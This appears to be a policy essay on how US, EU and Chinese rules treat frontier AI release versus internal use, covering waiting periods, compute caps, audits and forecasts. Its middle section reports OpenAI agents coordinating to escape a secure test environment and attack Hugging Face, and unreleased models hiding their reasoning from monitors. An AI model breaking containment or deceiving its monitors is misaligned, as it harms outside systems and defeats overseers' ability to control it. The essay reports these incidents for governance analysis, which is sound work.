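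Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes a bill that would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have had to write safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

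Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that skips debate and a recorded vote but fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected, arguing that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the growing number of state AI laws, and warned against legislating hastily. Brian Schatz, a Democratic co-sponsor, asked whether companies heading towards the largest stock market listings in history would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price.

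The Senate never voted on the bill, so its failure is weak evidence of how many senators support it. Cruz's objection still matters more than most senators' would, because he chairs the committee that would normally consider a bill on this subject.

The 45-day rule would have applied only to models that a lab meant to release, and the lab's staff could have kept using a model during the wait. Anthropic's score on its capability index rises by about 29 points a year, or 3.6 points in 45 days, and its internal models are already about 5 points ahead of its public ones on average. If the full 45 days were added to existing delays, the gap between internal and public models would grow by about 70%. The real increase would be smaller, since the board could do its work while the lab ran its own pre-launch tests.

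### Other federal bills

Cruz had been negotiating a stronger measure with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would require developers to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophe, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws, possibly including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. This helps explain Cruz's objection to Warner's bill, since he seems willing to let the government stop a release only if judges can overrule it and federal law overrides state AI laws.

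The negotiators had published no text by mid-September. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the day of the accord.

An earlier Warner bill would have required developers to give a model's weights to the National Security Agency at least 21 days before bringing the model into interstate or foreign commerce, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). Developers who didn't comply would have been fined at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. That minimum is about 0.05% of Anthropic's daily revenue in the third quarter, which was about $185 million. A Warner bill of July 2026 (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines a frontier model by how well it performs, or could be modified to perform, tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. That definition would not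 become outdated as training gets more efficient, but someone would have to test each model to know whether it applied.

Other bills would apply to a model before its release:

- The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The government could order a shutdown or restrictions, as Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reports. A shutdown power could reach internal models too, and OpenAI's attack on outside systems, which prompted the bill, involved one.
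- The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte, would provide for federal oversight of the development of frontier AI as well as its deployment.
- The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report dangerous behaviour and security failures. Penalties could reach $2 million per violation, with each further day counting as another violation, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*.

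Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had earlier drafted a broader bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would write the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, into law and suspend state regulation for three years, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). If Congress passed the suspension without a federal duty to report on internal use, regulators could know less about unreleased models than they do under SB 53.

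Several senators also pushed for AI legislation in September. John Kennedy, a Republican, sought unanimous consent for an AI Emergency Button Act, but the Senate blocked it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on another bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). Hawley wants mandatory testing before deployment. Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence altogether. As of mid-September, none of the three proposals had a scheduled vote, according to Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026).

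Support for federal legislation is fairly broad and includes Republicans, but the bills' sponsors disagree about who should test models, whether courts should make the final decision and what should happen to state laws. Barring a serious accident, a new federal statute is unlikely in the next few months.

### China's draft export controls

China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The commerce ministry said that companies could still export most AI technology freely. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's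 *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, so DeepSeek's existing models would stay available. It would also simplify licensing for open-source exports. If a future research-automating model fell under one of the 23 headings, its developer would apparently face a new requirement to get permission before publishing the weights. The simplified licence might be a formality, or officials might use it to block a release.

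China's draft does not restrict foreigners' use of models that run on a lab's servers, as the US government did in June when it stopped foreigners from using one of Anthropic's models. A Chinese lab that could not get a licence for its weights could still sell foreigners access from data centres in China, though it would lose the advantages that open weights have for a company short of chips. The draft would therefore probably lead Chinese labs to stop releasing the weights of their strongest models but still offer the public access to them.

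### Whether the rules favour keeping a model internal

| Rule | Main trigger | Covers internal use? | Can it stop a release? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Size of the training run | Yes | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Yes, through reports | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code | Placing a model on the market | Disputed | Yes | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
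| Executive order of June 2026 | Planned release | Hardly | No | None |
| White House Accord | Training or deployment | Yes | No | None |
| Warner's blocked bill | Planned release, for early access | Partly, through standards and incident reports | Possibly, through enforceable standards | Unclear |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | Planned release, for the power to block | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
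| China's draft controls | Export | No | Yes, for open weights | Fines or prosecution under existing trade law |

The American rules that clearly cover internal use of AI models don't let regulators block a model, and the proposals that would let them do so mostly apply at release. The EU comes closest to having a law that covers internal use and lets regulators block a model, but only if its courts accept the broader reading of the AI Act.

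The worked example from earlier gives an idea of how much a release-only rule could matter. A lab with all the money it needs gained $100 - 40m^2$ million dollars by releasing its best model, where $m$ is how productive computing power is in research compared with today. Release cost it $30 million in staff time and lost lead. Let a new law add $c$ million to the cost of release alone. The lab then stops releasing when

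$$100 - 40m^2 = 30 + c \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = \sqrt{\frac{70-c}{40}}.$$

Without such a law, the lab stops releasing its model at an $m$ of about 1.32. If the law adds $20 million per release in tests, lawyers and expected fines, the lab stops at 1.12, so a much smaller research advantage is enough to keep the model internal. If the law instead adds the same cost for every frontier model the lab uses, whether or not it sells the model, the lab pays either way and the threshold stays at 1.32.

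A waiting period has a weaker effect. If the lab loses 45 days of a year's gain from release, the cut-off falls only to about 1.28. A one-in-four chance that officials will block the model after the lab has spent the $30 million lowers the cut-off to about 1.22. On these assumptions, a lab has more reason to fear an unpredictable veto than a fixed review period. This is a reason for published criteria, which the administration's framework lacks.

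The record doesn't yet show labs withholding models to avoid release rules. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new flagship models after the June interventions, and a lab that needs revenue to buy chips has strong reasons to accept a review. If, in the example, each dollar of revenue brings back $1.50, the extra $20 million lowers the cut-off from about 2.1 to 1.9. Research would then have to become nearly twice as productive before the law changed the decision.

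There is also a reasonable case for rules triggered by a model's release. The risk that a model helps a stranger build a weapon arises when customers get access, so it makes sense to test for it before release. Regulators can also see a launch, whereas they would need access to company secrets to enforce a rule on internal use, and a badly designed rule of that kind could delay the safety research that labs do with their own models. These reasons justify extra checks on misuse at release, but they don't justify relying on the same trigger for research automation, because its risks begin inside the lab.

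Lawmakers could remove most of the bias by changing when a review starts. If the 45 days in Warner's bill ran from the day a lab's staff first used a model widely, the lab would have to submit the model whether or not it planned to sell it. The review would often end before the lab had finished building safeguards for customers, so it would add little or no delay to a release.

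## Proposals to delay internal use or require public release first

Rules that apply only at release leave a lab free to use its best model privately, so several people have proposed rules for private use. Some would make a lab wait before using a new model for AI research, and others would make it release the model publicly first. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued early on that an AI model can do harm while only its developer has it, unlike cars and toys, which can be tested just before sale because the main danger is to the customer.

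### Amodei's three essays

In June 2026, Amodei asked the US government in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to regulate frontier models much as it regulates aircraft. Until then, Anthropic had mostly supported transparency laws, because nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take. He thought Mythos Preview had changed that and that binding rules were now needed.

Under his plan, a qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's deployment. It could use this power only for those four risks, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Although the plan counted automated research as a danger, its main remedy was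 to block releases.

By September, Amodei wanted labs to improve their models more slowly, because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He writes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous one might behave. He now thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He expects labs to need the government's help to agree on joint limits, because the law makes some forms of coordination difficult.

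In November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally, and accept mandatory outside testing and embedded evaluators. The government could block training and internal use as well as sales. The remaining principles were a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and a more general power to control the pace of frontier development, for example by blocking models that reach a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

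Amodei wants a defined process for these decisions, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements, given how immature the science of risk assessment is. Lifland still prefers such a process to letting companies weigh the risks of their own work.

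### The waiting period

Amodei's November essay proposes a speed limit that would make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of later models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

As an experiment, Anthropic has committed to a shorter wait of its own. Once it finishes training a frontier-advancing model, it will not use that model for capabilities research for 14 days. The commitment doesn't mention other uses, so staff could presumably test the model or use it for safety research during that time. According to Lotz, Amodei also said that no security incident had prompted the six-week delay in training Anthropic's next model, and that the company would extend the delay if necessary.

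A waiting period before internal use doesn't require a lab to release anything, but it could still narrow the gap between internal and public access. Anthropic's public models trail its internal ones by about two months on average. With a 60-day wait, its capabilities researchers would often start using a new model at about the same time as customers.

Much depends on when the clock starts, because labs save many versions of a model (checkpoints) during training and can use one before training ends. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a more exact rule:

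1. The lab sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies a checkpoint's exact weights.
2. For a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90, the lab may use that checkpoint only for safety testing. It may also continue training it.
3. The rule covers a family of models once any checkpoint is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait.
4. In an emergency, the auditor may let the lab use one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident.

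Comparing each model with the last one to complete its wait prevents a lab from avoiding the wait through a series of small steps, none of which would count as a significant advance on its own.

### How much time a wait would buy

The AI Futures Project has used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of waiting periods. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate how much they would delay superintelligence. Since both sets of estimates come from one model, their broad agreement doesn't confirm either.

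| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The AI Futures figures are medians of wide distributions. Lifland assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental model improvement, which he calls generous. A rule that covered only large advances would have less effect. The 14-day estimate depends on labs keeping up the practice throughout the period of rapid progress.

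The delays are modest because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers carry on with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse. A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose a lab waits $w$ days before using each new model, and research with the older model goes $r$ times as fast as it would with the new one. During each wait the lab loses $w(1-r)$ days of work, so over $n$ generations it loses

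$$n\,w\,(1-r).$$

If the older model is half as useful as the new one ($r = 0.5$), a 60-day wait delays the lab by 30 days per generation, or 120 days over four generations. If it is 90% as useful, the total falls to 24 days. The formula holds only while a generation takes longer to build than the wait. A control rod would matter most once a lab can build a successor faster than that, and the wait would then slow the lab more because it would have to work with a model two or more generations old.

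Häggström (2026) makes a similar estimate for Anthropic's 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If there are six more model generations before humans lose control, and no progress during the waits ($r = 0$), the total delay is $6 \times 14 = 84$ days. Häggström considers this hopelessly inadequate and wants labs to stop unilaterally. Amodei thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and the world would lose the technology's benefits.

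Delaying a training run has even less effect if other research continues. In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by two or three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. Amodei called the same delay "very substantial" in a race where leads last a few months. Both can be right, because six weeks may erase much of a company's lead over competitors while hardly changing when someone first reaches a given level of capability.

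The proposed 60-to-90-day wait is too short by Amodei's own standard, because he thinks another year or two would greatly reduce the risk. An agency could lengthen the wait, but the law would first have to create or choose that agency.

Lifland wants much more time because he thinks researchers need many years, not just one or two, to learn how to align superintelligence. That is far longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks very low risk probably requires an international agreement. He would pause capabilities research now and try to negotiate one. Amodei is more optimistic about what careful companies and domestic rules can achieve, which explains most of the difference between their proposals.

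Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggested in August that labs do AI research only with models that finished training about nine months earlier. This would slow progress and also delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to serve its own goals.

An alternative to delaying internal use is to limit computing power. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of a lab's computing power from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine a cap with a deployment lag, because a cap works immediately while a lag has more lasting effects.

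A cap on computing for research would also encourage release without requiring it. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, capabilities research falls from 64% of a lab's computing to 19%, and the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. In the earlier worked example, a lab limited to 15 units for research would have 85 left to sell. Selling its best model would earn it $1 million more per unit, or $85 million. That exceeds the $30 million cost of release no matter how productive research becomes, unless the lead the lab gives up also becomes more valuable.

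### Public release before research

Patel supports Amodei's waiting period but would require the lab to sell the model to the public during it. No lab could use a model to build its successor until the model had been publicly available for at least 90 days. Patel expects this to help labs find and fix alignment problems, alert governments to what AI can do, limit the leading company's power and weaken the race between labs.

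The rule would not require a lab to release every model it trains, or to release any model immediately. The lab could first build classifiers and other safeguards, and the public version could refuse to do frontier AI research. In Patel's example, Anthropic could have used Mythos for its own AI research only if Fable had also been available to the public. Outsiders would therefore get a product and a chance to study the model, but not necessarily its research abilities.

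Brinton proposes that labs use only publicly released models for internal research, though they could use them as soon as they are released. Brinton argues that the long delay before release makes AI development less transparent and intensifies the race. In Brinton's view, the rule would be clear, protect the labs' revenue and let the United States keep its lead over China, but it would not slow progress enough by itself.

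At first, Brinton's rule would delay Anthropic's researchers by about two months, the current average lag. Patel's would delay them by about five months if launches took as long to prepare as they do now. But labs would have a strong reason to launch sooner.

Patel's rule would also reverse one of the incentives in the earlier worked example, where a lab stops releasing its best model once that model makes research productive enough. Under the rule, the lab would have to release the model before it could get most of that productivity, so it would have more reason to release a model that is better at research.

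The law would need a strict definition of public release. Otherwise a lab could comply by selling a few subscriptions at a very high price, or by releasing a small distilled version while using the full model for research. The earlier test of whether almost anyone can buy a model with the same weights would rule out releasing only a distilled version. The law would also need to require enough capacity at an affordable price, so that a few expensive subscriptions wouldn't count as public release.

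### Openness without public release

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, argued against secret development more generally in a 2025 essay, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. One of his two main arguments is that if only a small group inside a company knows how capable its AI has become, too few people can look for flaws in its alignment. The other is that secrecy gives the company's leaders, and perhaps a few officials, control over a very powerful technology before anyone else can object.

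These arguments support disclosure more directly than public release. In 2024, Kokotajlo and Dean Ball asked labs to disclose important new capabilities while models were still in development, publish the goals they train models to follow, explain why they consider their systems safe and protect whistleblowers. A lab could do all of this without releasing a model. But release lets outsiders check a lab's descriptions, which matters if they have reason to doubt those descriptions.

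*Model access for third-parties* suggests giving outside safety researchers the same access as a lab's staff. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan would have similar access, but their job is to check the lab. Equal access would also let researchers at universities and nonprofits use the lab's best model for their own alignment work. The lab could vet them, so the risk of misuse would be much smaller than with public release. The public would still depend on what those researchers were free to publish.

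### A shared limit on capability

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants labs to agree on how capable their models may become. He expressed hope for a slowdown in September, when OpenAI reported its progress on automating research (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). In November he proposed shared limits based on a measure called perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Labs would promise not to cross a limit until researchers had better ways to understand and monitor the models beyond it.

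Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has never seen. If it gives probability $p_i$ to the $i$th token that actually appears, its log-perplexity over $N$ tokens is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i.$$

A lower score is better. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports OpenAI's scores as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for more recent models. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and a model scoring 0.8 gives it about 45%. The difference is only about 8 percentage points, but Pachocki writes that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics began to appear below 0.8.

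Pachocki prefers perplexity to ordinary benchmarks because he thinks labs can game benchmarks more easily. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the proposal but objected that labs can game perplexity too and that it doesn't track a model's full range of abilities well. Kaplan also warned that it could push labs to focus on post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. Anthropic would rather compare several measures, though it later shared some of its own perplexity scores.

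Kaplan's last objection is especially important for automated research because labs use reinforcement learning in post-training to make models better at long tasks, and a model can improve at those without getting better at predicting text. A lab that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore still build a much stronger AI researcher. The advantage of Pachocki's approach is that a lab could not avoid the limit by keeping its model private.

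### Too dangerous for the public, too dangerous for research?

Patel and Brinton argue that if a lab can't trust a model with the public, it should not let that model build the next one. Patel compares using such a model internally to leaving a dog that is too dangerous for the park at home with a baby. A model inside a lab may have access to the code, training data and test environments that shape its successor, so a hidden flaw could spread to later models.

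The argument is convincing when a lab fears what the model itself might do. If a model deceives the people who monitor it, withholding it from customers does not make it more honest, and using it for AI research gives it more opportunities to cause damage, so private research could well be the worse choice. The employees who told Mills that unreleased models hid their reasoning were describing this kind of danger.

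The attack on Hugging Face, in which an unreleased model played a key role, shows that the danger is real. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that coordinated over several months to break out of a secure test environment, then attacked Hugging Face as a self-described "collective". By Amodei's account, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, and some sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei thinks a more capable, equally misaligned group could have caused a catastrophe.

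The incident supports Amodei's proposals for outside testing and for a power to block internal training and use more strongly than it supports a waiting period. The agents were supposed to be working in a test environment, and the waiting-period proposals still let labs test their models during the wait. Better containment and monitoring would have addressed the problem more directly.

The argument for these proposals is much weaker if the fear is misuse by customers. A model might behave well for honest researchers but help a determined stranger build a biological weapon. A lab can keep the model from that stranger by not selling it, while its own staff use it under supervision. Employees can also misuse a model, and thieves can steal one, but they are far fewer than the potential customers.

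Patel replies that the problems a lab must solve before release are a subset of those it must solve before a model can safely build its successor. In his view, a monitor that can't detect a customer making a weapon can't be trusted to find rogue agents in a data centre. This is partly right, because both tasks require a lab to understand what a model is doing. But a classifier for a public model also has to withstand millions of people trying different tricks, which an internal monitor doesn't. A lab that holds back a model should therefore explain which danger it is worried about. If it is worried about the model's own conduct, it should also explain why its researchers are using the model.

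### Rivals, rushed launches and enforcement

How a waiting period or release requirement affects competition depends on which labs it covers. A wait that binds only one lab lets others catch up, and Pachocki fears that a company that slows down alone would hand control to one that doesn't. A rule for every American lab removes that problem within the United States but doesn't bind Chinese labs. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States can tolerate some delay because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. That advantage could shrink if export controls failed, or matter less if China pooled its computing power and American companies did not.

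Lifland and colleagues point out that slower American progress would also give Chinese companies weaker models to distil and less to steal. Requiring public release would do the opposite by making each research model available for distillation. Patel would let the public version refuse frontier AI research. This would prevent rivals from using it directly for that work, but they could still copy its other abilities.

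A release requirement could also lead to rushed launches. Under Patel's rule, a lab can use a model for successor research 90 days after releasing it, so each day cut from work on safeguards before launch brings that date forward by a day. A law could remove this incentive by also making labs wait at least, say, 150 days after training, so that they would gain nothing by launching before day 60. Mandatory tests before release would help too, but a slow or hostile regulator could then delay the lab's research as well as the release.

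A delay to internal use is difficult to enforce because most of that use happens on a lab's own computers. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nobody can verify such a delay without audited records of how the lab uses its computing power. Otherwise the lab could run the forbidden model on chips the auditors don't monitor.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how such records might work. A lab would log every job with details such as who ran it, on which chips and, where relevant, with which model. It would then sort the jobs into capabilities research and other work, publish the totals perhaps every two weeks and have an outside auditor check them. Dean and Larsen believe that strong auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if a lab tried to cheat, but acknowledge that executives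 might lie or that staff might conspire without the executives' knowledge.

Hidden computing power is a bigger problem for a waiting period than for a cap on computing. A lab that hid 6% of its computing power would exceed a cap only slightly. Under a waiting period, it could use that 6% to get research ideas from the forbidden model, then test them with an older one. Auditors would need to trace where ideas came from, which is harder than counting chips.

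Leicht (2026) writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that there is also no agreement on what a slowdown should involve. Leicht expects governments to attempt one soon anyway, and warns that they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one. The public-release part of Patel's rule is simple to check, because anyone can see when a model goes on sale. Checking whether the lab's researchers had already used the model to build the next one would still require the audited records.

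## Forecasting whether a given model will be released

The events of 2026 settled some of the predictions that researchers, forecasters and traders had made about how labs would handle models that automate research.

### What AI researchers expected in 2025

For *AI Researchers’ Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had left one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviewer asked them to suppose that AI could significantly accelerate AI research, and to say whether organisations would deploy such models or keep them internal.

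Twenty people gave a clear answer. Ten expected labs to keep the models internal and four expected public release. The other six thought it would depend, for example on what governments did or on which lab built the model.

According to the paper's abstract, 17 of 25 people expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. This prediction is broader, so someone who expected labs to sell a weaker version and keep the best one could be among the 17 but not the ten. Field and colleagues do not reconcile the two figures. Even if the 17 include all ten and all six, at least one other person among them either expected public release or had no clear view on the narrower question. The figure of ten out of 20 is more useful for forecasting whether a particular model will be released.

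The researchers' reasons matter more than the totals, because a forecaster can check whether each reason still applies.

| Reason | Points towards | Interviews that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Release would help competitors | Internal use | 12 |
| Computing power is scarce | Internal use | 10 |
| Others could copy or misuse the model | Internal use | 6 |
| Labs need revenue and investment | Public release | 10 |
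| Governments would step in | Public release | 7 |
| Some labs' culture or business model favours openness | Public release | 6 |
| Outside users know fields that the lab doesn't | Public release | 4 |
| Secrets leak anyway | Public release | 3 |

Ten people mentioned financial pressure but only four expected public release, so at least six of the ten did not think the pressure would be enough to bring it about. A startup founder disagreed, arguing that people "overrate the chances" of secrecy when labs need to raise another $20 billion every year.

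The sample is small and not random. Ten of the 25 came through the authors' professional network or other participants' recommendations, and people who think a lot about self-improving AI were probably more likely to take part. Even if the 20 had been chosen at random, the 95% confidence interval for the share expecting internal use would run from about 27% to 73%. One author worked alone to devise the categories of reasons, so nobody measured whether a second reader would have sorted the interviews the same way. Claude sorted the answers into "internal", "public" and "conditional". The question also didn't specify a time frame, so someone who expected a six-month delay and someone who expected permanent secrecy could both have answered "internal".

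### How those expectations held up

The six interviewees who gave conditional answers have been the most accurate so far. The interviewer asked about models that can meaningfully contribute to developing frontier AI. Labs put several such models on sale in 2026, including Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which counts against the flat prediction that labs would only use them internally. But Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to chosen organisations, blocked frontier AI development in Fable 5 and had no plans to sell Model 2. One interviewee had predicted that labs would keep their largest models and sell cheaper ones distilled from them. Another reason given in the interviews was that labs could sell versions with restricted abilities, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

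The term used for these models originally meant AI that could replace any remote researcher at a leading AI company. Under that stricter definition, the question would still be open, because nobody has yet released or withheld such a model.

The predictions about government were mostly wrong about the direction of intervention. The seven people who mentioned intervention as a reason for release expected officials to stop labs from keeping powerful models to themselves. One frontier lab researcher said that "the FBI would raid them". Others expected gentler methods, such as transparency rules and mandatory access for government agencies. In 2026 American officials mainly restricted access instead, objecting to more Mythos partners, forcing Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and staging the launch of GPT-5.6. Anthropic's promise to give officials early access to its models is closer to what the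 seven expected, but it doesn't give the public access.

In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) looks back on the interviews and writes that participants also worried that governments could restrict access, though government intervention appears in the paper mainly as a reason to expect release.

Company culture was also a weaker guide than it seemed. One interviewee thought Meta's commitment to open weights might lead it to release its models, but Meta has since moved towards closed ones.

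### The release pattern in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) makes a more specific prediction. In its scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its competitors and uses each model internally before deciding whether to sell it.

| Date in the scenario | Model | Speed of algorithmic progress with it | OpenBrain's decision |
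|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times normal | Releases it after competitors match its previous model |
| Late 2026 | Agent-1-mini | Not given | Releases it at a tenth of the cost of Agent-1 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times | Withholds it, citing danger and wanting to focus on research |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 times, rising to 10 by June | Keeps it in-house |
| July 2027 | Agent-3-mini | Not given | Releases this weaker, cheaper version as competitors catch up |

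In AI 2027, the fictional lab OpenBrain releases just enough to stay ahead of what others sell. Competition limits real labs in much the same way, but a lead of up to nine months lets OpenBrain hold back more. The White House in the scenario tightens security but doesn't stop a launch, so AI 2027 did not predict the kind of intervention that came in June 2026. It did foresee a lab keeping Britain's AI Security Institute uninformed, which OpenBrain does by defining "deployment" as external deployment only. The real institute lost access to new OpenAI and Anthropic models in September 2026, though the stated reason was different.

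Comparing the dates requires care because AI has not kept to the scenario's schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they revised this to about 75% in July. But after METR's work at Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up overall progress by 1.7 times, a level the scenario reaches five months later.

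By that measure, November 2026 corresponds to April 2027 in the scenario, when OpenBrain has two generations of unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI released new flagship models that November, so they were more open than OpenBrain at a similar level of acceleration, at least until Anthropic paused general releases at the end of the month. One likely reason is that real labs have smaller leads.

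### Forecasts made during 2026

Forecasters on the platform Manifold also predicted when the public would get a model from any developer that matched Mythos Preview on at least three of five benchmarks, a question that Mantic mirrored. On 19 April they thought June was the most likely month, at 32%, and gave November or later 14%. By 9 May they had cut June to 20% and raised November or later to 37%, according to Mantic. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June.

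The forecasters had been more accurate in April. News of the White House's objection to more Mythos partners, which came out between the two dates, may have misled them, since a dispute about who gets early access is weak evidence of whether a lab can finish its safeguards. Anthropic removed much of the uncertainty on 28 May by announcing that it planned a wide release within weeks, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported. A lab's announcement that it will launch soon is much stronger evidence than its general statements about openness or caution.

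On 24 June, Polymarket prices implied a 93% chance that Anthropic would restore Fable 5 for American customers by the end of August, according to Orrery, which tracks the market. The model came back a week later.

In mid-2026, *Model access for third-parties* gave a 10% chance that Mythos-level models would be the last generation on general sale. Fable 5.1 and 5.2 don't clearly rule this out, because they may belong to the same generation, and Anthropic's November pause makes the estimate more relevant. The paper also predicted that labs would probably not sell superhuman AI researchers before superintelligence, which has not yet been tested.

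The same author admits misjudging what would keep outsiders from getting access. Before Mythos, the author would have guessed that labs would turn away organisations with poor security. Anthropic instead chose its first partners for the critical software they maintained, and nationality soon became the obstacle. A forecast should therefore assign some probability to obstacles that nobody has listed.

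In October, FutureSearch, a forecasting service, gave a 31% chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing one of its thresholds for automated research by the end of 2027. If it did, Google's rules would require a safety case before release, so the forecast helps estimate whether Google's later models will face a stricter test.

### A worked forecast

A release by a large American lab usually has to pass three stages. The lab has to want to release the model, its rules have to allow the release, and the government must not block it. Suppose the question is whether almost anyone will be able to buy the model within six months of the lab's staff starting to use it widely. For a frontier model of 2026, a forecaster might use these illustrative numbers:

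- a 0.7 chance that the lab wants to release the model ($W$)
- a 0.8 chance that its rules allow the release, given that it wants to ($R$)
- a 0.85 chance that the government doesn't block the release, given both of the above ($G$)

The chance of release is then

$$P(W)\times P(R\mid W)\times P(G\mid W,R) = 0.7\times 0.8\times 0.85 \approx 0.48,$$

where the vertical bar means "given". Each stage is likely to go well, but the model is slightly more likely than not to stay off the market.

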